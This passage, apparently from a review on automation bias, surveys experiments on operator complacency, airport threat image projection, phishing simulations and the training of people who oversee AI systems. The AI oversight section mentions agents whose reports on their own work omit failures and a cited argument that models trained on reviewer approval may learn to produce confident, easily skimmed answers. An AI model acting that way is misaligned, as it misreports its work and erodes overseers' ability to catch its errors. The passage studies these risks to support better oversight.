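An early failure therefore appears to have cut the error rate by more than three-quarters. Manzey and colleagues report a probability below 0.03 that chance would produce such a difference. But there were only 11 errors in total, so the conclusion depends on a few people. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts better, gives a probability of about 0.049 for the same figures, just below the usual threshold of 0.05.

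Almost all of the benefit came from the groups with five correct diagnoses. After 20 correct diagnoses, two people with the early experience and three without it made the error. These counts are too small to show whether the effect had faded or lasted.

Over the two hours, students whose automation failed early looked at 97.4% of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis, compared with 92.0% for the other students. The difference did not shrink reliably over time, but it was modest because the other students were already checking nearly everything.

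### Looking without taking it in

More checking does not guarantee that people will notice a wrong diagnosis. Of the 11 students who followed the aid's wrong diagnosis, five had opened every reading they needed to see the error. The simulation stopped as soon as they accepted the diagnosis, and the researchers asked what they had seen. Four of the five could not report the readings correctly. Three of these four said that the flow of nitrogen had been normal, as the aid's diagnosis implied, when it had been much too low. Only one student followed the aid knowing that the readings contradicted it, and that student could not give a clear reason.

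An earlier experiment by the same group, with 56 students, also suggested this problem. Eighteen of the students with an aid followed its first wrong diagnosis, and 11 of those 18 had opened all the necessary readings. Students who noticed the error spent much longer on each reading than they did when the aid was right. Those who opened contradictory readings but missed the error spent no extra time on them.

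These students resemble the pilots who looked at the label for the wrong autopilot mode and did not act on it. Their training had taught them to check, and they kept checking after they had stopped thinking about the result. A trainer who scores only whether people open the right display would give them full marks. A better exercise might require trainees to state the reading they expect, open the display, and report the actual reading before they accept the aid's advice. The Berlin experiments did not test such an exercise.

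### Can training prevent automation bias?

Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in 2010 that simple practice cannot overcome complacency and that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Manzey also worked on the experiments in which practice with failures helped. The 2010 conclusions are mostly consistent with those experiments when read closely, although they appear to contradict them.

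"Simple practice" is different from practice with failures and feedback. Participants in the 1993 experiment had plenty of practice, including failures in every block, but those whose automation had constant reliability kept missing them. If a participant overlooked a shifted pointer, it returned to normal after ten seconds, so the participant might never learn of the miss. Bahner's trainees, in contrast, heard after each unit how many faults they had detected. Feedback may therefore be what helps people learn from failures, although no experiment compared the same failures with and without it.

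There is also little evidence that more ordinary practice helps. Singh, Tiwari and Singh gave 120 non-pilots ten minutes of manual practice, followed by 30 or 60 minutes of training with automation of low, moderate or high reliability. They then measured how well the participants detected automation failures in a flight simulation. In their summary, they report that constant high reliability increased complacency, and they mention no benefit from the longer training. In the 1992 report, by contrast, whether constant automation caught 56% or 87.5% of malfunctions made no detectable difference.

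Whether training prevents automation bias depends on whether "prevent" means eliminating the error or making it less common. In every Berlin experiment, some people still followed a wrong diagnosis after training. Training did make the error less common in the 88-student experiment, which Reichenbach and colleagues presented in the same year as the review. A reduction from 20% to 5% would be valuable to an employer, even though some operators would still err.

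Researchers still disagree about how much to expect from such training. The successful experiments tested students within hours of a failure, on the same kind of failure, with an aid they had used for a day at most. The review drew on a wider range of studies, including some with experts and teams. Failures in training probably reduce complacency towards the function that failed, at least for a while. The evidence does not show that they make people sceptical of automation in general, and general scepticism would have its own drawbacks.

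### The cost of lost trust

In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Parasuraman and Riley distinguish misuse of automation (relying on it too much) from disuse (neglecting it). They name false alarms as a common cause of disuse and observe that designers often ignore how rare the dangerous condition is.

Suppose a fault is present in one of every 1,000 periods, and an alarm sounds in 99% of periods with a fault and 1% of periods without one. In 100,000 periods, the alarm will sound for 99 of the 100 faults. It will also sound in 999 of the 99,900 periods without a fault, so only 9% of the alarms will be real. An operator who has learned from experience to ignore this alarm is acting rationally, but will miss nearly every fault it detects.

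A course that exaggerates how often the automation fails could also make trainees perform worse overall, if they respond to the failures by refusing its help. In an experiment with 17 military aviators, relying on automation significantly improved performance, even though it was only 70% or 90% reliable.

In the 88-student experiment, trust fell sharply after the early failure. It took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover, and even then it stayed lower than among students who had seen no failure. At the final wrong diagnosis, trust fell in both groups, but less among students who had already seen one. Better checking outlasted the loss of trust, which is encouraging for trainers because an operator can check an aid carefully and still regard it as useful.

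The extra checking seems to have added little time. Students who experienced an early automation failure did not take significantly longer to accept or reject a diagnosis, but checking took only a few clicks. In a plant where an operator has to phone a colleague to have a valve inspected, a course that increases checking could slow the response to real faults.

Some people keep using automation after it fails. Gawron describes experiments in which Riley let people choose whether to have a computer sort characters into letters and numbers for them. Only 35% of students used it under normal conditions and 50% under high workload, and the proportion did not drop after it failed. In a follow-up with pilots, a third kept using it the whole time it was failing. Trainers should therefore watch for trainees who ignore a failure as well as those who overreact to it.

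Differences in trust produced by training can also disappear quickly. In the experiment with a week between training and test, people who had trained with a reliable aid and those who had trained with an unreliable one came to trust the aid about equally during the three-hour session. Their recent experience had apparently replaced what they had learned in training. This is a problem for any employer whose automation is very reliable, because every uneventful day at work counteracts what the training taught.

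Trainees may keep a more useful lesson if they learn what a failure affects and what it leaves intact. In another experiment, people learned the logic of an autopilot, some through guided exploration. In six test scenarios, they had to diagnose the failure and choose autopilot modes that still worked. The guided explorers diagnosed more failures correctly than the other groups, and chose suitable modes faster than the control group. The crew of flight 1951 lacked this kind of knowledge about their faulty altimeter.

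### Drivers who supervise a car

Drivers of partly automated cars face the same problem with much less training than pilots or plant operators. In a car with Level 2 automation, the system steers and controls the speed, but the driver must watch for hazards and take over when the system can't handle the situation. In their simulator study, Greenlee and colleagues found that drivers get worse at detecting hazards during such a drive.

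Cabrall, Eriksson and de Winter (2018), in *How to keep drivers engaged while supervising driving automation*, reviewed how manufacturers tried to keep drivers attentive. Owners' manuals told drivers to stay aware of the traffic or keep their hands on the wheel. Most cars inferred attention from steering movements, touch or lane position, and warned drivers who seemed disengaged. Tesla had the longest series of warnings. If a driver ignored the first message to hold the wheel, the edge of the display started to pulse after two seconds, and two beeps followed after 15. After 30 seconds, the system announced that it would be unavailable for the rest of the drive, and the car began to slow down.

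These warnings came too late to help with a sudden hazard, because a car at 100 km/h travels more than 400 metres in 15 seconds. They were also based on the wrong measure, since a driver can hold the wheel without noticing that the car has failed to detect an obstacle.

The manuals resemble the instructions given to the Berlin students who were told only that the aid could fail. If drivers respond as those students did, most will be unprepared for their first failure. Researchers who favour simulator training propose letting drivers experience an icy road or a near-collision and learn when to trust the automation and when to override it. Drivers could also practise with faded lane markings or a stationary vehicle ahead, if these are known weaknesses of the system.

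Such practice would have to cover both takeover requests, in which the car sounds an alarm and the driver has to regain control, and silent failures, in which the driver has to notice without an alarm that the car is doing something wrong. If driving resembles the Berlin simulation, practice with takeover requests will do little to prepare drivers for silent failures, because it only teaches them to respond to an alarm. This practice might even encourage them to wait for one.

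A trial of driver training needs to measure both detection and response. Suppose a driver sees a stopped lorry as soon as it comes into view but waits two seconds for the car to brake. At 100 km/h, the car travels another 56 metres. Eye-tracking alone would miss the delay in braking, and braking data alone could not distinguish this driver from one who had not seen the lorry. The first driver needs to learn that the car may not brake for a stationary vehicle, while the second needs to learn where to look.

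The trial should also include hazards that the car handles correctly, to show whether trained drivers are better at recognising failures or just more likely to brake. Unnecessary braking on a motorway is dangerous.

*AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), uses Tesla drivers as its case study of how users contribute to automation bias. The two influences it names are people's knowledge and experience of the technology, and their confidence in themselves and in the system. Classroom teaching can supply the knowledge, but the Berlin results suggest that people change their behaviour only after an actual failure.

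Cabrall and colleagues sorted the recommendations in influential research on supervising automation into six types, one of which covers training, rewards and selecting suitable people. About half of the studies made recommendations of this type, while at least 70% recommended supporting people's understanding of the system or making better use of information from their surroundings. Only about 5% suggested avoiding the supervisory role. These figures count recommendations and don't measure how well each approach works.

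The least popular recommendation is that a car should either leave the driver in control of steering or speed, or remove the driver from the task entirely. Banks and colleagues suggested this after analysing videos of people using a Tesla's Autopilot on real roads and seeing signs of complacency and excessive trust. A manufacturer that followed this advice would not need to train drivers to supervise, but it would have to give up partial automation until its cars could drive unsupervised.

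## Keeping the skill up between rare events

Operators who have practised with failing automation return to jobs where it hardly ever fails, so almost every careful check finds nothing. Airport screeners are an extreme case, because they search thousands of bags for weapons that almost nobody packs. Many airports therefore add fake weapons to the X-ray images. This practice shows how far an employer can keep people ready between rare events, and whether they would stay ready without it.

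### Why people miss rare targets

In most laboratory experiments on visual search, half of the displays contain a target, compared with only about 0.3% of cases in routine mammography. *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) therefore compared common and rare targets in an artificial baggage-screening task. When the share of displays with a target fell from 50% to 1%, misses rose from 7% to 30% of targets. This rise in misses when targets are rare is called the prevalence effect. It differs from the vigilance decrement, which is a decline in performance over the course of a watch.

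How often each kind of target appears also matters. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-search game with 78 illegal items. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The rare and common items were different objects, so frequency may not explain the whole gap.

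Researchers disagree about why people miss more targets when targets are rare. In easy searches, some misses are slips of the hand by people who have got used to pressing the "no target" key. Fleck and Mitroff showed this in 2007 by letting people correct their last answer. But the effect persists in harder searches. When Wolfe's group used X-ray images of luggage, people missed a larger share of targets when targets were rare, but they also raised fewer false alarms, and their d′ rose. That pattern suggests a higher response criterion. People may also give up the search sooner. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (2026) proposes instead that people mentally disengage more often when targets are rare.

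Observers can also become increasingly cautious about reporting signals, in what Gawron describes as a "vicious circle". They judge how common signals are by how often they report one, so when caution makes them miss weak signals, they conclude that signals are rarer than they thought and become more cautious still. Observers who never learn about their misses cannot break this circle.

### How much caution is reasonable

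Some of this caution is rational. Suppose a share p of all bags contains a threat. What a screener sees in an image may be more likely to come from a bag with a threat than from a harmless one, and the likelihood ratio, L, is the number of times more likely it is. The odds that this particular bag contains a threat are then:

L × p/(1 − p)

If a miss and a false alarm are equally costly, the screener should report a threat whenever these odds exceed 1. The evidence therefore has to pass this threshold:

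L > (1 − p)/p

The threshold is 1 when half of the bags contain a threat. It rises to 49 when one bag in 50 does (0.98 ÷ 0.02), and to 99,999 when one in 100,000 does. With the normal curves of signal detection theory, the matching criterion is c = ln(threshold)/d′. For a screener with a d′ of 2.5, the results are as follows:

| Bags with a threat | Ideal threshold | Threats detected | Harmless bags reported |
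|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 | 89% | 11% |
| 1 in 50 | 49 | 38% | 0.25% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99,999 | 0.04% | Almost none |

The screener's eyesight and knowledge are the same in every row. When one bag in 100,000 contains a threat, the screener makes the fewest errors by clearing nearly every bag.

Wolfe's searchers missed 30% of targets when one display in 100 contained a target, fewer than they would have missed by the same rule. Someone who misses 7% of targets at a threshold of 1 has a d′ of about 2.95, and by that rule would miss 53% when targets are that rare.

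Airports do not regard the two errors as equally serious. Gawron's general formula therefore also includes the good and bad consequences of each outcome. In a simplified version, the threshold is (1 − p)/p multiplied by the harm from a false alarm and divided by the harm from a miss. If missing a bomb is 100,000 times worse than searching a harmless bag, the threshold for one threat in 100,000 bags comes back down to about 1. The screener should then open roughly one harmless bag in nine. But a screener sees the queue that a needless search causes, and may never see the result of a miss in a whole career. Daily experience therefore pushes the criterion towards the bottom row of the table.

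### Bursts of frequent targets

In 2007 Wolfe's group tried seven ways to reduce the prevalence effect. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (2017), these included having two people search together and forcing people to respond more slowly. Detection of rare targets improved only when the group inserted short bursts of trials in which targets were common and people received feedback. The bursts also raised false alarms, as expected if they lowered people's criterion for reporting a target.

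Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes a similar result with newly trained American screeners. They searched five sets of bags, and forbidden objects were common only in the fourth. They did better on that set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth, where such objects were rare again. Practice may explain some of this improvement, since the screeners had practiced most by the fifth set.

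Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, examined why bursts work. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among similar L shapes. The main task had 250 displays, 10% of them with a target and none with feedback. They added 50 displays with feedback. Some students saw these in a burst in the middle, with a target in half of them, and others saw them scattered throughout, with a target in every one. Both arrangements increased detection of the targets in the main task, and neither was clearly better. Scattered targets are more practical at work because nobody has to stop for a block of exercises.

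In a second experiment, students searched for two targets, a T and an O. When all the planted targets were Ts, they detected more of the real Ts but no more of the real Os. Eye-tracking in a third experiment helped explain this. People looked first at shapes that resembled the frequently planted target, and they less often missed a target because they never looked at it. Planting targets had directed their search to certain features without making it more thorough. This is a serious limitation for anyone monitoring automation, since the next failure may not resemble the planted ones.

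A fourth experiment tested whether people need the feedback. Overall, planted targets raised detection from 68.7% to 74.4%, and the gain did not depend reliably on feedback. Becker and colleagues conclude that planted targets work mainly by making people think targets are more common. They still recommend feedback, partly because the group that received it detected more overall, and partly because without it, a planted target that someone misses cannot change their expectations.

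False alarms stayed below 2% in that experiment, with or without planted targets. Becker and colleagues therefore think people may have become more sensitive, not just more willing to report targets. But false alarms were too rare to calculate d′ or c, so a lower criterion remains possible. The real targets were also far more common than bombs are.

Planting targets may not be the best use of an expert's time either. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) found that inserting known cases into a set of mammograms did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each one. If the problem is partly boredom, simpler remedies may help. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) reports a benefit from both motivation and false feedback.

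### Threat image projection

Broadbent wrote in 1964 that people had often suggested inserting artificial signals to keep radar watchers and industrial inspectors efficient. Airports do this with threat image projection, or TIP. Buser (2023), in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, describes how it works:

1. The system selects a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife, bomb or other forbidden object and merges it with the image of a passenger's bag. Airports typically do this to between 1% and 4% of bags.
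2. The screener examines the image as usual and presses a button if something looks suspicious.
3. The system immediately shows whether it had planted a threat. If so, it removes the false object, and the screener checks the real bag again. If not, colleagues search the bag by hand and test it for explosives.
4. If the screener overlooks a planted threat, a message says so.
5. The system records the result under the screener's own user ID.

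In the European Union, screeners whose detection rate is too low must take remedial training and pass a test before they resume work. The American screening agency, the TSA, presents the system as on-the-job training, and its *Threat Image Projection* says the planted images keep officers "focused and attentive".

A screener who examines 1,000 bags a shift at an airport that plants a threat in one bag in 50 encounters 20 planted threats every shift. If one bag in 100,000 contains a real threat, the screener encounters one real threat and 2,000 planted ones every 100 shifts. A screener who detects 88% of the planted threats will miss about 240 of them in that time and hear about each miss at once, but probably nobody will find out if the screener misses the real one.

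With the planted threats, about one image in 50 contains a weapon. If misses and false alarms are equally bad, the ideal threshold for reporting a weapon therefore drops from 99,999 to about 49. A screener still needs strong evidence to report one, but no longer has good reason to assume that every bag is harmless.

The benefit may be smaller for any one kind of weapon. If the airport divides its 20 planted threats equally among 78 kinds of object, each kind appears in about 0.026% of bags, well below the 0.15% that made items hard to find in the game. Practice with one kind of knife probably helps with others, because the bursts in Wolfe's experiment worked even though the planted guns and knives differed from the real targets, but it might not help screeners find an unusual bomb. With a smaller library of images, screeners would see each object more often, but they would memorize the images.

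### Evidence from airports

Becker and colleagues cite research in which detection rose at airports that adopted TIP, compared with airports that had not. Screeners also said TIP made the work more engaging. The comparison between airports is the most direct field evidence that planting threats improves detection, but airports that adopt a new system may also differ from others in their staff, training or machines. Outsiders cannot easily check the American results because the government classifies the system's performance data.

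Buser analysed over 1.2 million planted threats from four years at one European airport, along with 1,194 covert tests in which people tried to carry real forbidden objects through in their bags. Screeners detected 79.5% of the objects in the covert tests. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on planted threats had 48% higher odds of passing a covert test, which would raise a 79.5% chance to about 85%. An airport can therefore use the scores to identify screeners who need help. The results do not show that seeing planted threats improved anyone's detection, because every screener saw them.

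The average detection rate for planted threats rose over the four years. Buser thinks screeners had more likely become familiar with the images than better at detecting threats. She recommends replacing perhaps 10% of the images every year. The volunteers who practised finding knives in X-ray images likewise did worse once the knives changed.

Screeners may also recognise that an image is planted because it looks unrealistic. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 screeners to rate 600 planted images from their own airport. About a third of the images had a visible flaw, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These problems affected 65% of the images with loose items in a tray but only 8% of those with a bag.

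An obviously fake image does more harm than just wasting a trial. The threshold of 49 applies only if screeners cannot tell planted threats from real ones. Screeners who can tell them apart know that a convincing weapon is as rare as ever, and they may learn to search for flaws that a real bomb does not have. Two-thirds of the images looked realistic, so Riz à Porta and colleagues argue that the system still serves its purpose, and the link with the covert tests supports their argument.

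Screeners can also raise their scores by reporting more bags. The system at Buser's airport could not measure false alarms, because it recorded only the total share of bags that screeners sent for a search. Some newer systems project images of whole bags, including harmless ones, so the airport can count both hits and false alarms and calculate sensitivity.

### Simulated phishing

Many employers use a similar method against phishing, the use of deceptive emails to obtain passwords or other access. They send staff harmless imitations, and anyone who clicks the link sees training material. In 2025, Ho and colleagues reported that simulated phishing and training had a very small benefit in a trial among hospital staff.

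An earlier experiment at a large company, described in *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), had an even less encouraging result. Half of the employees who fell for a simulated message were meant to see a training page. That group clicked on more of the simulated messages than the other half (3,593 against 3,087) and took a dangerous action more often (2,730 times against 2,155). Some people in the training group never saw the page, or saw it only after their one dangerous action, so the training cannot have caused the whole difference. Still, the researchers found no sign that it helped.

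Both halves received simulated messages, so the comparison in *Phishing in Organizations* measures only what the training page added, not whether the messages themselves are useful. Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024) found in *Content, Nudges and Incentives* that the benefit of such programmes comes from periodically reminding employees that phishing exists. Employees rarely read the material, because they lacked time or did not think it useful. The researchers concluded that phishing is a problem of attention more than knowledge, even among the employees who are easiest to deceive, and that making the training compulsory does not help. This agrees with Becker's fourth experiment, in which planted targets worked without feedback.

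Planted threats might do more for screeners than simulated emails do for hospital staff, for several plausible reasons. A screener's whole task is to look for threats, while a nurse reading an email about a patient or a rota has to think of phishing in the middle of something else. The screener in the example sees 20 planted threats a shift, whereas a monthly phishing exercise provides only 12 simulated emails a year. Screeners also learn about both their successes and their misses. An employee who leaves a simulated email alone usually hears nothing, and may not have read it.

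The phishing experiments compared people who received training with people who did not, whereas the airport research compared airports, or better screeners with worse ones. A randomised trial of TIP might find a smaller benefit than its supporters expect.

The comparison with phishing may be the more relevant one for people who monitor automation, because pilots, like nurses, have other work to do and probably need a timely reminder more than a page of advice.

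### What fades after a course

A person who did well at the end of a course may do worse six months later because they have forgotten what a signal looks like, which lowers their sensitivity. They may also have learned from experience that signals are rare, which raises their criterion. A refresher course can restore the memory of the signal, but it can do little about the criterion, because the trainee returns to work where signals are as rare as before.

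Expectations can change quickly. In a laboratory experiment by Buser, professional screeners examined X-ray images for an hour. They changed how readily they reported threats between the first and second 20 minutes, apparently because they were adjusting to how often threats appeared. If people adjust that fast, any readiness to report signals that they gain from a course with frequent signals could disappear on the first day back at work.

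Memory for the signals probably lasts longer, but the experiments are little help to employers choosing a refresher interval. New drivers trained to anticipate hazards still looked in better places a week later, and few other studies of detection training tested people after a longer gap. An annual or six-monthly refresher is therefore largely an administrative choice. The right interval probably also depends on how often the job provides practice.

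An employer could work out how often to schedule refreshers by testing a third of its operators one month after a course, another third after three months and the rest after six, with no refresher before the test. Each person should take only one test, because a test is also practice. The employer could then see roughly when detection starts to fall, and could count hits and false alarms separately to tell whether people had forgotten the signals or become more cautious about reporting them.

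With planted signals, each person can take a refresher when their own scores fall, but this requires a lot of data. Buser found that each screener had to be shown about 100 planted threats before 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners rather than chance. Decisions that affect someone's job require about 170. The screener in the example would be shown 100 in five shifts, but the average screener at Buser's airport was shown only 345 in half a year.

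A screener whose true detection rate is 88% will usually score between about 82% and 94% on a set of 100 planted threats, so a fall to 80% would probably be noticeable. Most operators are tested on far fewer events. A plant operator who faces six simulated faults a year could easily detect all six or miss two without any change in ability. The employer would have to combine the results of many operators, which would show when the group needs a refresher but not which members do.

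An employer can tell whether planted signals have taught a lasting skill only by stopping them for some people and checking whether, months later, those people still detect more than they did before the programme began. If they soon fall back to their earlier level, the improvement depended on the signals. Airports seldom have reason to try this, and it would be hard to do well. To have a good chance of detecting a fall in the detection rate from 80% to 70%, an airport would need about 290 covert tests of screeners who still get planted threats and 290 of screeners who don't. At the rate in Buser's data, about 25 tests a month, that would take nearly two years.

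Performance that depends on prompts is still valuable if the prompts can continue. An airport can run TIP indefinitely, so nobody needs to know how screeners would do without it. Performance without prompts matters more in a cockpit or a power station, where planting false signals is riskier. A fictional gun disappears when the screener presses the button, but an operator who believes a false pressure reading might open a valve. Gawron compares false signals to crying wolf and warns that they can give operators a wrong idea of the system's state. She also cites an experiment in which irrelevant signals greatly delayed people's response to real ones.

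### Taking a task back from the automation

Another way to keep people ready is to let them do the automated task themselves for a while. *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996) tested this with the kind of flight simulation that had revealed complacency three years earlier. Participants worked for three 30-minute sessions, and the automated task was monitoring the engines.

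Everyone detected few automation failures in the first 40 minutes. In the middle of the second session, one group took over the engine task from the automation for ten minutes. In another group, only people who had been detecting too few failures took over. The control groups left the task to the automation throughout. Once the automation was running again, both groups with a manual period detected significantly more failures than before.

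This improvement continued after the manual period ended, so it was not just an effect of doing the task by hand. But the experiment ended about 40 minutes later, too soon to show whether people had acquired a lasting skill. They may have learned what a fault looks like by dealing with every fault, not just the few that the automation missed. They may also have come to expect faults more often, as Becker's students did with planted targets, and that expectation could fade as the automation goes on working. The change of activity may have refreshed them too, since a telephone call restored performance in Mackworth's experiment.

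Handing back a real task has an advantage over planting a false signal because everything the operator sees is true. It also gives practice in the manual work, which the operator will need if the automation fails completely. But the operator is busier during those minutes, so the changeover should come when other work is light. The operator also gets little practice in detecting faults if none occur in that time. Faults were frequent enough in the simulation for ten minutes of manual work to make a difference, but an operator in a power station could run a pump by hand for a whole shift without seeing one.

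Giving the task back only to the people who need it would save time, but the employer must first know who they are. Parasuraman and colleagues could identify them because they had programmed the failures and could count how many each person caught. An employer whose automation rarely fails would have to get that information from a simulator.

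## Training people to oversee AI systems

Pilots and plant operators mostly watch for readings that differ from a known normal value. People who oversee AI systems may have to judge a page of text, a program or a diagnosis, often with nothing to compare it against. Some do this all day, while others use an AI system for their own work and are the only people who check its output.

### Errors that look like good work

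An instrument fault can be obvious, as when the altimeter on flight 1951 showed an impossible height of minus 8 feet during approach. Errors from a large language model, the kind of AI that produces text and code, can be harder to notice because the model writes wrong answers as fluently as right ones. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe further difficulties in checking AI output. Long texts and programs often have no single correct version, and models sometimes invent facts or fail in unfamiliar ways. AI agents, which use such models to carry out many steps on their own, produce plans and commands faster than anyone can read them. An agent's report on its own work may also leave out a failure.

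Suppose an agent writes a program that should add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but the program ignores refunds. It runs without an error message and gives the right total for every customer who has never had a refund. To find the mistake, a reviewer has to think of refunds first, and can then either read the code with them in mind or enter a charge and an equal refund, which should leave a balance of zero.

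*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example. An AI tool examines a CT scan of a patient's head, highlights regions that may be bleeding and gives a probability of bleeding. A radiologist or emergency doctor then decides what to do. If the tool highlights a harmless region, the doctor can examine that region and reject the finding. If it misses a bleed, nothing on the screen draws the doctor's eye to it, and the low probability is reassuring. The doctor may not find out about the bleed until the patient gets worse.

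These features rule out some methods that work elsewhere. Detection becomes automatic only when the signal always means the same thing, which is often not the case for people reviewing AI output. Feedback requires someone who knows the right answer, and these reviewers often have no one who does.

### Thirty-six programmers and a coding agent

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) began with interviews of 12 regular AI users. Some said they checked less when they were in a hurry or after the system had done well for a while. One had become more careful only after an AI cited an article that did not exist.

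The researchers then gave 36 people with at least basic knowledge of Python six short tasks to complete with a coding agent. The agent's first attempt was correct in two tasks. In two others it had a silent defect: it broke one of the requirements but still passed the automatic checks. In the remaining two, the checks failed and a comment explained why. Participants could read, edit and run the code, and ask the agent questions. The researchers warned them in the instructions that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code.

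Participants fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome (39%). They were usually confident even when they had missed one, rating their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of those 43 tasks. They had not been idle, either. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far the checking got in each task:

| Stage reached | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did more than run the required checks | 65 |
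| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26, plus 2 by other routes |

Most of the losses came between the first two stages. In 23 tasks, people made only general checks, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to check its own work. In five others, they produced a result that exposed the defect but misread it, much as the Berlin students opened the right readings without taking them in.

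Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those in which they missed it. Part of that difference was probably time spent fixing the defects they found. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People with more experience of AI agents did no better than those with less.

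Halfway through, the researchers showed participants how their first three solutions had done. The share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% in the first half to 51% in the second. They made extra checks about as often as before but recognised 54% of the defects instead of 31%. This resembles the benefit of knowledge of results. However, everyone saw their results, so the improvement may instead have come from practice or suspicion. One participant said that failing a task made them think there "might be a trap". The main measure also counted only defects that people fixed, so it can't show whether they became more likely to reject or spoil correct code.

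A visible failure seemed to make the programmers more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 tasks involved six people, so this is weak evidence. The result differs from the one in Berlin, where students' extra checking after an early failure did not fade reliably over two hours. The students had a fixed set of readings to open, whereas the programmers had to invent a new test for each task, which may be harder to keep up.

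Typing was a more informative sign of lapses than eye movements recorded with smart glasses or heart rate recorded with a watch. Neither of those measures reliably distinguished the tasks in which people caught the defect. People who caught a defect spent 62% of the task without typing, compared with 43% for those who missed it, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. An employer who took constant typing as a sign of attention would therefore tend to reward the people who missed defects.

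### Why distrust is not enough

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people answered questions after seeing a model's two preferred answers. When the model was right, 77% adopted its suggestion, but 61% also did when it was wrong. People who rejected a wrong suggestion were right only 28.9% of the time, compared with 22.0% for those who adopted it. Training that only made people more suspicious would therefore have left most of these answers wrong. People showed no such overreliance when they answered smaller parts of a question without seeing the model's answers.

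Expertise provides some protection against wrong AI advice. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and people recruited online made decisions about tutoring with AI labels. When the label was wrong, tutors made the wrong decision 66% of the time and the people recruited online did so 75.5% of the time. When the AI gave its reasoning in text, the two groups did not differ reliably. Both groups did better on the same questions without any AI suggestion.

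Reviewers may also have too little time to use what they know. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, asked experts in psychology and computer science to check an AI system's grading of 82 test answers in 20 minutes, less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to focus on borderline grades, or on the kinds of answer the AI tended to mark too generously. A course could teach reviewers to set such priorities if someone has already found out where the AI tends to go wrong.

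### Does overseeing erode the skill it needs?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the situation gets worse over time because "oversight degrades the overseer". Their argument has four steps:

1. Judging a piece of work requires much the same knowledge as doing it.
2. People who hand the work to an AI get less practice at it, and newcomers may never learn it.
3. Most requests for approval turn out to be harmless, so people start approving them without much thought.
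4. When the AI makes a serious mistake, the person in charge is therefore poorly prepared to notice it.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made a similar argument about industrial automation in 1983. Mitchell and colleagues add that the decline could reinforce itself. Developers train models partly on people's approval, and tired reviewers tend to approve confident answers that are easy to skim. Models may then learn to produce more of these answers, which would make careful review even less likely.

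The evidence in Mitchell and colleagues' position paper is uneven. Some of it consists of developers' own accounts of losing concentration. They also cite a study in which people who used a language model to write essays had weaker brain connectivity, but that study did not test whether months of reviewing AI output make someone worse at finding errors. Mitchell and colleagues describe the training loop as a potential problem, not an observed one.

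The closest evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths called adenomas that can become cancerous. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) cites a study of several medical centres by Budzyń and colleagues. After the centres introduced AI that helps detect adenomas, doctors working without it found at least one adenoma in 22.4% of procedures, down from 28.4%. The study measured the relevant skill, which is performance without the aid after a period of regular use. But it was observational, so differences in the patients or in the doctors' effort could explain some of the fall.

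Mitchell and colleagues argue that people may not adapt to AI agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns documents for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent acts and the user has to follow its plan as it unfolds. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents change. In the programming experiment, people who often used agents were no better at catching defects than those who used them less, which gives this argument some support. But the experiment compared different people at one time rather than following them as they gained experience.

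### How much skill to keep in reserve

Gan and Gan ask how much checking skill an organisation should maintain in case its automated checker fails. Their model uses signal detection theory and treats the reviewer and the checker as independent sources of evidence. The squares of their sensitivities then add up:

d′² = baseline + human skill + checker

The baseline, 0.25 in their example, is what people can detect without special training. If reviewers wrongly reject 5% of good work, the share of errors they catch follows from the earlier formula for d′:

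z(errors caught) = d′ − 1.645

With these numbers, a better checker makes human skill seem less valuable. If the checker contributes 2.25 and the reviewer has no special skill, the total is 2.5, so d′ is 1.58 and the organisation catches 47% of errors. One unit of human skill raises this to 59%. If the checker contributes 16, the same unit raises detection only from 99.1% to 99.4%. An organisation that compares costs with benefits will therefore pay for less practice.

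Gan and Gan simulated an organisation that makes this choice repeatedly and bears the full cost of the errors it misses. These are the results after the checker has worked for a long time:

| Checker's contribution to d′² | Human skill kept | Errors caught with the checker | Errors caught when it first fails | Errors caught ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.25 | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
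| 6.25 | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| 16 | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

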